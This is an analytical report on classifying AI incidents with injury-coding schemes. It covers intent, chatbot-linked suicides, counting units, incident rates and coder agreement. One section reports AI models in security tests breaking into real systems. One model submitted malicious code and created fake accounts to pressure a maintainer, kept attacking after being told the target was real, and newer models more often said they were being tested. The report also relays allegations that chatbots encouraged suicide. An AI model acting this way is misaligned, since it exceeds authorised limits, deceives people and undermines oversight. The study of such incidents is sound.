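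The rule for bystanders to violence transfers best to AI incidents. If a gunman misses his target and hits a passer-by, the coder records an assault. If criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient suffers because her surgeon can't open her scans, the coder would also record an assault, even if the criminals only wanted money from the hospital. But the rule requires an attack. Somebody who floods a social network with AI-generated health rumours may not be aiming at anyone, and a coder would have to decide whether the campaign counts as violence.

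### Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot

The hardest cases for the intent axis are probably suicides that follow long conversations with a chatbot. Several families have sued over such deaths, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the conversations often ran to thousands of messages.

On 11 June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, which appears to cover the same suit, describes the allegation as being about the chatbot's design. These are different claims about human purpose, because somebody at the company chose the design, while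 a chatbot can produce an encouraging reply that nobody there wanted.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he began using ChatGPT in 2023, for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and died by suicide in April 2026.

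The complaint alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas without prompting, in order to deepen his engagement. It also alleges that when he asked about suicide, the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, claims that OpenAI's negligence caused the death. The San Francisco Focal's article of 1 December reports no court finding on any of these claims.

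A verdict against OpenAI might not settle the company's intent either. According to The San Francisco Focal, a California judge is handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, most of which allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside product liability law. None of the three claims normally requires proof that a company meant to hurt anybody.

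An injury coder would record the intent in the Habib case as self-harm. That is correct on the reported facts and would remain correct if a court accepted every allegation. The coder would presumably also record self-harm if a human friend had encouraged him, because the category describes what the person who died did on purpose. Recoding such deaths as assaults would make coders decide the lawsuits. It would also remove the deaths from suicide statistics, which people who work on prevention would resist. Harrison reports that ICD-11's developers met "strong resistance", partly over the priority given to suicide, when they considered putting mechanism before intent in the combined codes.

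The coded record of a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot would not show that a chatbot was involved. The intent is self-harm, the mechanism and object describe the physical means, and the place is wherever the person was. The death would appear in the suicide column of the standard mechanism-by-intent table, alongside deaths that had nothing to do with AI. A public health agency that wanted to count suicides that followed conversations with chatbots would have to go back to the original files, which would help only if someone had kept the transcripts.

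### The chatbot as a risk factor

The ICECI's violence module may have a place to record the chatbot. When the intent is self-harm, the coder can record "proximal risk factors", which are recent crises or problems in the person's life, such as a bereavement, an illness or a conflict with a partner. The manual warns that these factors may not be causes, so entering a bereavement records only that it happened shortly before the self-harm.

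This warning makes the axis attractive for disputed cases. A coder could record that a person had recently discussed suicide with a chatbot without taking a position on whether OpenAI was at fault, so both the families and the company could accept the entry.

The existing categories would need an addition, though, because using a chatbot isn't itself a crisis, as a bereavement is. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Mengesha and colleagues study conversations in which users "seek support regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm", and many of those users would have been at high risk without the chatbot. If a database recorded only contact with a chatbot, it would not distinguish chatbots that eased a user's distress from those that made it worse.

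The content of the conversation therefore needs its own field. The harm that Mengesha and colleagues want to count is a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them, which a coder can look for in a transcript without asking what anybody intended. An illustrative entry for the Habib case might read:

- **Intent of the person who died:** self-harm
- **Recent contact with an AI system about self-harm:** yes, according to the complaint
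- **What the system did:** encouraged or failed to discourage (alleged)
- **Basis:** lawsuit, no court finding as of 1 December 2026

Harrison's slides also propose using the activity slot in self-harm cases to record whether the act was suicidal, because the standard activity categories hardly apply to such cases. An AI database should record suicidal intent elsewhere, because it needs the activity slot to record what the person was using the AI for, such as homework or companionship.

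Alongside the Habib case, Tech Justice Law filed suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works that allege harm to mental health. The ICECI can't code such harm without a physical injury.

### Intent paired with an entity

The MIT causal taxonomy's separate "entity" field lets a coder name an AI system as the cause of a harm that nobody wanted, which looks like an improvement on the ICECI. But *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines an intentional risk as an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal" without specifying whose goal. Its example is an AI system that somebody has "intentionally programmed to act deceptively". The intention there is the programmer's, yet a coder could reasonably name the AI as the entity.

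The MIT definition of intent is also broader than the ICECI's. Suppose a company expects that a more affectionate chatbot will make a few users dangerously dependent, and releases it anyway to keep customers. The MIT definition would count the dependence as intentional, because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Under the ICECI it would probably be unintentional, because nobody's purpose was to hurt those users. Both definitions are defensible, but they would give different totals for deliberate harm from the same incidents.

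The illustrative codings below cover harder cases. In one, a woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Case | ICECI intent | MIT entity | MIT intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi drags a pedestrian | Unintentional | AI | Unintentional |
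| Florida State University shooting | Assault | Human | Intentional |
| Suicide after chatbot conversations | Self-harm | Human or AI | Intentional or unintentional |
| Sales chatbot programmed to deceive customers | None, without an injury | Human or AI | Intentional |

In the suicide case, "human, intentional" could refer to the user, who meant to die, or to the developer, if its staff expected this kind of harm. A coder who thinks the chatbot malfunctioned could choose "AI, unintentional" instead. An analyst who filters for intentional harm by humans would find only some of these cases, and couldn't tell which human the coder meant.

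Slattery and colleagues designed the fields to sort risks described in other documents, rather than incidents, and coded each risk as the document presented it. Intentional risks that arise after deployment and are caused by humans make up 18 percent of their catalogue, and those caused by AI make up 5 percent. The "other" category for intent combines risks whose intent the document doesn't specify with risks that could be either intentional or unintentional.

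Applying the fields to real incidents also changed what "entity" means. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the language-model tool behind the AI Incident Tracker and explains the entity as the one "responsible for the risk", whereas Slattery and colleagues ask for the main cause. A car's software can be the main cause of a crash for which its manufacturer is responsible. The tool saves a short justification with each label, so a reader can sometimes find out whose intent the language model coded.

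### Four roles with different purposes

At least four parties can have a purpose in an AI incident: the developer, the deployer, the user and an attacker, who interferes with the system or turns it against somebody. One person or company may fill several roles. The entries below are examples.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | User | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib case | Pending | Same company | Self-harm | None |
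| Florida State University shooting | Unintentional, on OpenAI's account | Same company | Assault | None |
| A firm sets hiring software to reject older applicants | Unintentional | Deliberate | The recruiter may not know | None |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a shopper's AI agent pay a thief | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Deliberate |

A single field can't hold these answers. Even with only three options for each role (deliberate, not deliberate and undetermined), four roles give 3⁴, or 81, combinations. A coder with one field has to pick one role, and would probably pick the role of whoever seems most to blame. The ICECI mostly avoids this problem because an injury seldom involves more than two people whose purposes matter, and its categories indicate which of them acted (the injured person in self-harm, somebody else in assault).

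Separate fields for each role would help, but coders would also have to state what the person intended. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states, in their suits, cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. If that is true, OpenAI deliberately made people dependent, but it doesn't follow that it deliberately caused a death. The ICECI's rule of judging intent by the incident rather than the injury is little help here, because it assumes a single event such as a shove. A design decision may come years before the harm and affect millions of people who are never hurt.

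For example, the developer's entry could read "design to increase engagement: deliberate (alleged); injury to users: no intent alleged". This is longer than a code, but it separates the design choice from the injury, and the two require different responses. A regulator can ban a manipulative feature whether or not anyone intended it to hurt people.

### Models that broke into real systems

In each of these cases, a person's purpose was at least a candidate for the intent field. A group of incidents in 2026 raised the question of whether an AI system's purpose belongs there too. They happened during security tests, while developers or outside evaluators were checking how well a model could carry out cyberattacks.

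Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company wants of its models. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

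In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing the model with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

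The institute then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested.

These incidents have also reached the courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' suits raise the danger of "rogue" agents that act "deceptively or maliciously against the intention of the user" and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

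An ICECI coder would record nothing for the UK incident, since nobody was injured. If somebody had been, the coder would probably choose "unintentional" under the dog rule. When a guard dog breaks loose from a training session and bites a stranger, the bite is still an accident, even though the trainer wanted the dog to bite something. In the MIT fields, the entity is presumably AI, but the intent is unclear. It is intentional if judged by the goal the model was pursuing, and unintentional if judged by the testers' goal, because they didn't expect the model to attack a real project.

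### Whether to code an AI system's purpose

People who favour coding an AI system's purpose can argue that everyone already infers intent from behaviour. A coroner, for example, infers a dead person's intent from what the person did, said and wrote. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to any system if doing so predicts its behaviour well. By that standard, "it was trying to get its code accepted" is a good description of what Claude Mythos 5 did with the fake accounts.

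Telling the model that the target was real did not reduce the attacks, so missing information was not the only problem, and fixing the network connection would leave part of the problem in place. A database that codes both this incident and the Cruise crash as "unintentional, AI" groups a model that kept attacking after being told the target was real with a car that misread a collision.

One argument against coding a model's purpose as intent is that the axis records human purpose, because deliberate harm by people calls for different countermeasures, such as policing and crisis lines. Those don't work on an AI system. The models in Anthropic's four cases were also carrying out tasks that people had set them, so it's a stretch to call the purpose their own, even if they pursued it in ways nobody wanted.

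The evidence about a model's purpose is also weaker than it looks. Claude Mythos 5 often answered that attacking would be harmful but attacked at the same rate anyway, so its statements were a poor guide to its behaviour. If newer models more often treat a scenario as a test, their behaviour in a replay may not show what they would do elsewhere. A coder working from a news story has even less evidence than the institute had.

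Accountability is another reason to be cautious about coding intent to the AI. People made the configuration error in Anthropic's tests, and people ran the UK test with the safeguards off. If the only intent recorded is the AI's, a reader may not look for those decisions. The risk is greater with the MIT scheme, because a coder who names AI as the entity can't also name a human.

On balance, an AI system's purpose shouldn't go on the intent axis. The practical argument for recording something is strong, however, and a separate field for the system's conduct would meet it without requiring coders to decide whether a model can intend anything. The values could be as follows, again as an illustration:

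- did what the user or operator asked
- made an error while doing it
- used means that nobody had authorised
- broke an explicit restriction
- undetermined
- unspecified

This could be seen as bringing intent back under another name, since the difference between an error and unauthorised means depends on what the model "knew". The UK institute's replay offers a way to test that difference by comparing *p*, the share of runs of the original scenario in which a model attacks, with *q*, the share in which it attacks when it also receives the missing fact. If *q* is much lower than *p*, missing information explains much of the behaviour, and "error" is a fair entry. "Error" is not a fair entry if *q* is about the same as *p*, as the institute found.

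The comparison fails if the model treats the added fact as part of a test. It also requires access to the model and a copy of the scenario, which the editors of a public database will rarely have. They would have to take the entry from an investigator's report and name the investigator, or record the conduct as unspecified.

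## Harms without a single victim, place or moment

The UK institute could replay its test because the incident had a known start, a known target and a log of what the model did. Injury coders also rely on most of this information. CDC's *Injury*, a glossary page, gives the definition that the ICECI's maintenance group adopted. That definition follows the energy account but specifies that the injury is a bodily lesion that appears soon after an acute overexposure.

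This definition assumes that something sudden happened to an identifiable person, that it began at a particular time, and that a clinician can diagnose the result. The coding rules depend on these assumptions. For example, to record where the person was when things started to go wrong, a coder has to be able to say when that was.

Langley and Brenner, two injury researchers, point out that an injury needs both the right kind of cause and the right kind of result. Bruising from a bleeding disorder isn't an injury, because nothing struck the body, and neither is a car crash that leaves everyone unhurt. AI incident databases often record only one of the two, either a faulty system with no known victim or a person in distress with no agreement about the cause.

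### Sudden injuries and slow diseases

When an exposure harms somebody slowly, doctors mostly call the result a disease. Langley and Brenner note that people often call the result of brief exposure to a toxic gas an injury, but may call the lung damage from long exposure to low concentrations of the same gas a disease. *Conceptual and Definitional Issues in Occupational Injury Epidemiology* (Hagberg, Christiani and colleagues, 1997) reports that William Haddon suggested a cut-off of 48 hours for the damage to appear, and calls damage that appears later a disorder.

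The boundary between injury and disease is a convention, but it affects what researchers count. Langley and Brenner see no basic scientific distinction between the two, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that injuries don't always happen suddenly. Yet SafetyLit, an index of injury research, focuses on sudden injuries rather than cumulative damage, according to its *Definitions, Inclusion Criteria, & Category Content*. A Canadian study of compensation claims, *Do Differences in Work Disability Duration Between Men and Women Vary by Province in Canada?*, left out occupational diseases such as asthma and cancer, partly because the timing between exposure and claim is different.

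Slow harm is also harder to measure. Hagberg and colleagues describe how a worker's tissue recovers from one small strain, but if more strains follow before it has recovered, their effects build up until the injury is detectable. A later strain no stronger than the first can then do much more damage, so adding up the exposures doesn't predict the harm. Something similar may be true of a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot until she stops seeing her friends. No single evening caused the harm, and her total hours of use would be a poor measure of how badly she was affected.

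Some long-running harms consist of separate events. *Getting on the Same Page*, a paper on terminology in blast research, defines chronic exposure as many acute exposures over a long period, and leaves each study to specify how long. A soldier caught in several bomb blasts has had several acute exposures, each with a beginning and an end. Wrongful debt letters that an agency sends over several years are also separate events, but an employer's continuous scoring of its staff's emails can't be divided in this way.

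Chronic AI harms probably need a second kind of classification, and occupational medicine offers a useful distinction. Hagberg and colleagues cite WHO's definition of an occupational disease as one with a direct, specific cause, such as asbestosis from asbestos. In a work-related disease, work is only one of several contributing factors. A debt created when software miscalculated somebody's benefits resembles an occupational disease, because a coder can attribute it to the software from a single file. The teenager's isolation resembles a work-related disease. Even a complete transcript might not show whether she would have withdrawn anyway, so researchers would have to compare many users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. An incident database can record her chatbot use and her isolation, but it can't establish whether one contributed to the other.

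### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used software to predict which families might be committing benefit fraud, a practice journalists exposed in 2018. According to CSET, the system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. The model treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so the accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families.

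It's unclear whether a database should count one incident or many when a failure recurs or one model harms many people. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among their open problems.

If a coder treats the whole affair as one event, the most specific place they can record is the Netherlands. The date could be when the authority first used the system, when it first accused an innocent family or when the journalists found out. The coder would also have to choose one intent for decisions that many officials made over a long period.

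Coding one event per family works better on most axes. Each family has a date when the payments stopped and a sequence of pathways, from a decision against them to the loss of something they were entitled to. But the place and activity would be nearly identical in thousands of records, and only somebody with access to the authority's files could create the records.

The coder could instead record a condition of exposure, as an occupational physician might record years of work with asbestos. The record would describe the system, the period of use, the people it scored and the number harmed, without needing a single moment or place.

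To compare these counts, suppose a benefits office scores the same 100,000 families every year for three years. It wrongly accuses 4,000 of them, including 500 that it accuses in two different years. One family scored for one year is a family-year.

| Unit of count | Dutch case | Invented office |
|---|---|---|
| The whole affair | 1 | 1 |
| Each family | Thousands | 4,000 |
| Each accusation | At least as many as the families | 4,500 |
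| Condition of exposure | 1 condition, with thousands of families harmed | 1 condition, with 4,500 accusations in 300,000 family-years (15 per 1,000) |

Suppose a second office scores 10,000 families for one year and wrongly accuses 450 of them. The two offices are equal if each affair counts as one incident, even though the first wrongly accused about nine times as many families. But the second office made 45 wrongful accusations per 1,000 family-years, three times the first office's rate.

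A compensation scheme needs the number of families, while a regulator deciding which system to shut down first needs the rate as well. A public database can reasonably keep one entry for the whole affair, as long as it records the number of people harmed in a separate field and nobody treats the number of entries as a measure of harm.

### What would serve as a diagnosis

A hospital's injury record starts from a diagnosis. Bank statements can serve that purpose for the Dutch families' debts, but the unequal treatment has no obvious equivalent. CSET classes the debts as tangible harm and the unequal treatment as intangible, so a database can include discrimination even if nobody lost money. This distinction doesn't settle what evidence is enough, how serious the harm was or how many people suffered it. The two harms may also have different victims. If a second nationality raised a family's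 risk score, the family received unequal treatment whether or not the authority later accused them.

Psychological harm is the closest to what injury coders already handle. *Injuries* (Norton and Kobusingye, 2013) reports that the definition of injury has broadened to include damage that results in psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation. The ICD has codes for depression and anxiety disorders, so a clinician can confirm that somebody is ill. But many distressed people never see a clinician or don't meet the criteria for a disorder, and a diagnosis doesn't show that an AI system contributed.

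Discrimination is harder because it may be invisible in any one case. A family with a second nationality can't tell from its own letter whether a family without one would have received the same letter. Somebody has to compare the groups or look inside the model. CSET describes a 2020 study in which a diagnostic AI trained on common X-ray datasets under-diagnosed some groups by gender, race and socioeconomic status. The study provided good evidence of a faulty system but identified no harmed patient. CSET calls this an "implied" harm, since the study didn't examine systems in use. A court ruling could also serve as the diagnosis of discrimination, although the same treatment may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

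With a loss of privacy, the disclosure is arguably both the cause and the result. The best evidence is probably a log of what information got out, whom it concerned and who received it. Such a log may show exactly how many people were affected, but not how severe the loss was. An address that reaches a stalker is a much worse loss than the same address in a leaked file that nobody opens.

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* that AI safety assessments should cover psychological harms but not systemic ones, such as damage to democratic institutions or the reinforcement of racial bias across a society. They say existing methods for identifying and evaluating risks couldn't handle such a broad category.

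That argument is more persuasive for engineers, who have to show that a system is acceptably safe, than for database editors, who only have to describe what happened. But the editors would have the same trouble if they tried to count systemic harms. Nobody knows how to define a unit of damage to democracy, for example, so a database could describe such harms in words and exclude them from its totals.

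### Why counts are not rates

Even if everyone agreed on the unit, the number of incidents in a database would not show how dangerous AI is. It is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which harm can occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If entries about chatbots triple in a year, chatbot use may have tripled, chatbots may have become three times as harmful per conversation, or journalists may have become more interested in them.

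The share of incidents that reach a database can be very small. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident has to pass through. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope. If 80 percent of cases got through each stage, the database would contain about 26 percent of them (0.8⁶). If half got through each stage, it would contain under 2 percent.

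A fatal robotaxi crash is likely to pass every stage on the way into an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Chronic harms are therefore the least likely to be in the database, as well as the hardest to code.

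People mistake incident counts for rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Incident Database blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

### A comparison with California's crash reports

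Abraham and colleagues wanted to know how much an analyst could learn from the AIID alone. They chose autonomous vehicles because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. The AIID had 75 incidents involving these vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, based on 565 news reports.

From January 2019, the AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199.

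Abraham and colleagues then used a statistical rule to assign each month to one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. The phases include "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They applied the rule to both series and compared the labels. The labels matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 percent. Kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was therefore:

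κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so an analyst with only the AIID could hardly do better than guess the phase in the state's data. The labels were for months, so the result doesn't mean that the AIID described individual crashes wrongly.

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months. Those months were labelled "no evidenced occurrence", a label that no month in the state's data received. The labels matched in about 13 of the other 39 months, which is better but still poor. The AIID's incidents also included Tesla crashes with a human supervising, so the two sources weren't recording quite the same thing. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates span only 74.

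Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID's monthly incident count was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, drove the number of incidents. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

They learned more by reading the reports and applying what they knew about the industry. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the data in June 2022, and the Cruise crash of October 2023. This is a sensible way to use a small database, although turning points are easier to pick out when you already know that Cruise later left the market.

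Deepfakes have no official record to check against and no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars measure programmers' interest and may be a poor indicator of how many fakes people make or receive.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

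Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent these problems by making analysts specify what they are counting before they start. Their SORT framework has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. Analysts then ask how many risk events happen within that timeframe among subjects with that opportunity.

Their main example is the number of conversations each year in which a US user seeks a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Because the unit is a conversation, one person could account for dozens of risk events, and no one has to die for an event to count.

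The study used a language model to search the AI Incident Database (AIID) for incidents that fitted the question and to estimate how many harms each entry represented. It also searched the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), and separately estimated the true totals from company statements, surveys and web traffic.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries that fully matched | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
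| Harms those entries represented | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM entries that fully matched | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Separate cases in the AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The AIID's two entries from 2024 were about individual suicides. Six of the twelve from 2025 were also about individuals, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies. The other three were composite narratives, meaning reports about a pattern rather than one event. They covered a warning from the American Psychological Association, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the assessment account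 for almost the entire increase in the harm count.

A single database entry can represent thousands of cases, because editors create entries from reports, and a report can be about one death or a whole platform. In the AIM, one death can also have several entries, because later articles about it can become separate entries. Removing duplicates and composite narratives reduced the AIM's 77 matches to three cases.

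The large harm count, 10,014, also needs some caution. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound, reasoning that true harm can't be less than recorded harm. But OpenAI's statement was about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, which is closer to the opportunity than to the risk event, because a user can show such signs and receive a good reply. If the language model counted those users as harmed, 10,014 isn't a firm minimum.

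The estimated number of harmful conversations was 60 percent of the number at risk in 2024 and about 33 percent in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, although total harm rose by about two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, they give this classification a 58.6 percent probability, compared with 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating", meaning that both exposure and harm per conversation rose.

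The fall in the rate depends heavily on data from one company. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Mengesha and colleagues used the company's published test results to estimate that the share of undesirable replies fell from about 60 percent to 8 percent by the end of 2025. They applied the 0.15 percent figure and this estimated decline to every chatbot in the United States. But OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be lower. Other companies' chatbots also may not have improved as much.

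Still, if the estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations is even roughly right, the AIID's two entries for 2024 captured about one in every 1.2 million. A sixfold rise in such a small sample is compatible with almost any trend in the rate.

SORT works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose how many people they target and few victims report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The Dutch case would be much easier. The tax authority would know how many families its system scored each year, and a review of its files could establish how many of those families were later wrongly accused.

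## Whether coders agree and have the facts

Most coders have only what somebody else wrote down, unlike a tax authority that can check its own files to count the families it wrongly accused. Two coders may read the same record differently, or the record may not contain the answer. These problems are separate, since both coders may agree that the record doesn't say where the incident took place.

### How far injury coders agree

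*CDC's Short Version of the ICECI* (Annest and Pogostin, 2000) reports the most detailed test of coder agreement on each axis, from a CDC pilot of a shortened ICECI for emergency departments. Eleven coders were given the same 100 written scenarios, 93 of which described injuries. Four coders from the Massachusetts health department had received the manual in advance and trained for eight hours. The other seven, who normally collect data on product injuries for a federal surveillance system, had a two-hour orientation. The table shows kappa within each group for the 93 injury scenarios.

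| Axis | Massachusetts coders | Federal system's coders |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Place | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Work-related or not | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Mechanism | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Activity | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Annest and Pogostin treat a kappa above 0.75 as excellent and one between 0.40 and 0.75 as fair to good. Activity had the lowest kappa in both groups. The groups differed most on mechanism, where coders must pick the direct cause from a chain of events. Training probably explains much of the gap, but the Massachusetts coders also came from a different profession and got continuing feedback.

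Some coders struggled to decide whether a case belonged in the data. Two of the Massachusetts coders recognised only one of the seven scenarios that involved no injury. Editors of AI incident databases must make a similar decision with a much looser definition.

The pilot's form also let coders tick any number of mechanisms. When they moved on to real hospital records, the Massachusetts coders ticked more than one mechanism in 2.6 percent of cases, and the federal system's coders did so in 22.9 percent. Annest and Pogostin concluded that coders should record only the underlying mechanism and the direct mechanism of the worst injury. The Cruise crash seemed to need a longer list of direct mechanisms, but coders would use such a list inconsistently unless the manual defined what counts as a separate step.

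The Childhood Injury Prevention Study tested the ICECI on 871 children aged 5 to 12. Its staff coded the children's injuries and, for comparison, what they were doing at other times, and were able to code every event, place and activity. For injuries, kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.93 depending on the axis. For the comparison periods, it was 0.94 for activity and 0.97 for place. Injuries may be harder to code consistently because coders have to decide which moment to classify. Coding the comparison periods also gave the researchers a measure of exposure in the same categories as the injuries, a measure that AI incident databases lack.

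### What the records leave out

Ahmadian, Salehi and Padidar (2021), in *International classification of external causes of injury*, tested the ICECI at a trauma centre in Kerman, Iran. A researcher interviewed 322 patients, or their relatives, for up to ten minutes each. Two coders then classified the answers and could get missing details from the patients. Their agreement had an overall kappa of 0.88.

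In *Structuring medico-legal autopsy data for public health surveillance*, Jia, Ungermann and colleagues (2026) coded 921 autopsy reports from Heidelberg in ICD-11, including external causes for the 423 non-natural deaths. The table compares how often each source supplied an answer, even if coders could only class it as "other".

| Axis | US emergency records (1,841) | Iranian interviews (322) | German autopsy files (423) |
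|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 99% | Not reported | 92% |
| Object | Not reported | 89% | 42% |
| Place | 61% | 96% | 94% |
| Activity | 59% | 98% | 31% |

The three groups of patients differ, but the contrast on activity is clear. American emergency staff often hadn't recorded what the patient was doing, whereas the Iranian patients and relatives could nearly always say when asked. The Iranian hospital's own records were no better than the American ones, and only one of the 322 contained all seven core axes.

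Activity also has the weakest categories. Ahmadian and colleagues found 25 cases with details that the ICECI could not classify, and in 18 of them the detail was the activity.

### Why intent looks easier than it is

Coders in the American pilot could record intent in about 98 percent of hospital cases, but 86 percent of the cases were unintentional. When two coders classified the same 127 hospital records, all but four were unintentional, so Annest and Pogostin left intent out of their table of kappas for those records.

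Agreement is much lower for self-harm than for transport injuries. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies of ICD-10 injury codes. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 overall, 0.93 for transport injuries and 0.48 for self-harm. On average, the self-harm codes identified only 35.5 percent of the cases that a closer review found. Few studies contributed to each average, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

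Those hospitals mostly had the patient in front of them. Someone coding a death that followed conversations with a chatbot usually has less information, unless a lawsuit has made the transcript public.

Harms that leave no wound are also hard to code. In *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance*, McKenzie, Scott and colleagues (2011) had auditors recode Australian hospital records. The original coders had most often missed psychological abuse and neglect. McKenzie and colleagues avoid calling either set of codes "correct", because the auditor could have been wrong. A high kappa doesn't prove that codes are correct either, since two coders can make the same mistake.

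### Agreement on AI incidents

CSET's coding procedure is stricter than most hospitals'. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators classified every incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Paeth and colleagues don't give a kappa. They report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

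CSET's answers also combine two cases that injury coders separate. Annotators enter "maybe" for whether anyone deployed a system if they have too little information or if the use is unclear. A "maybe" could therefore mean that a news story never mentioned deployment ("unspecified" in ICECI terms) or that investigators couldn't establish whether it happened ("undetermined").

Careful coders would disagree about some incidents under any scheme. Paeth and colleagues describe reports that group many Tesla crashes together without the details needed to separate them. They also discuss an incident in which YouTube allegedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It's unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, although it may have harmed society.

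Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the public from facts that nobody can recover, such as the contents of a destroyed device log. Mandatory reporting would help only with the first kind. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are a good way to handle both. Annotators explain each label, so an editor who later finds better evidence can change "potential" to "known".

Coders do much better when they have internal records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents from an AI service's production records into four root causes. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). Four categories are easier to apply than a long list, but the result suggests technical causes aren't inherently hard to code. Journalists seldom have access to such records.

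### Language models as coders

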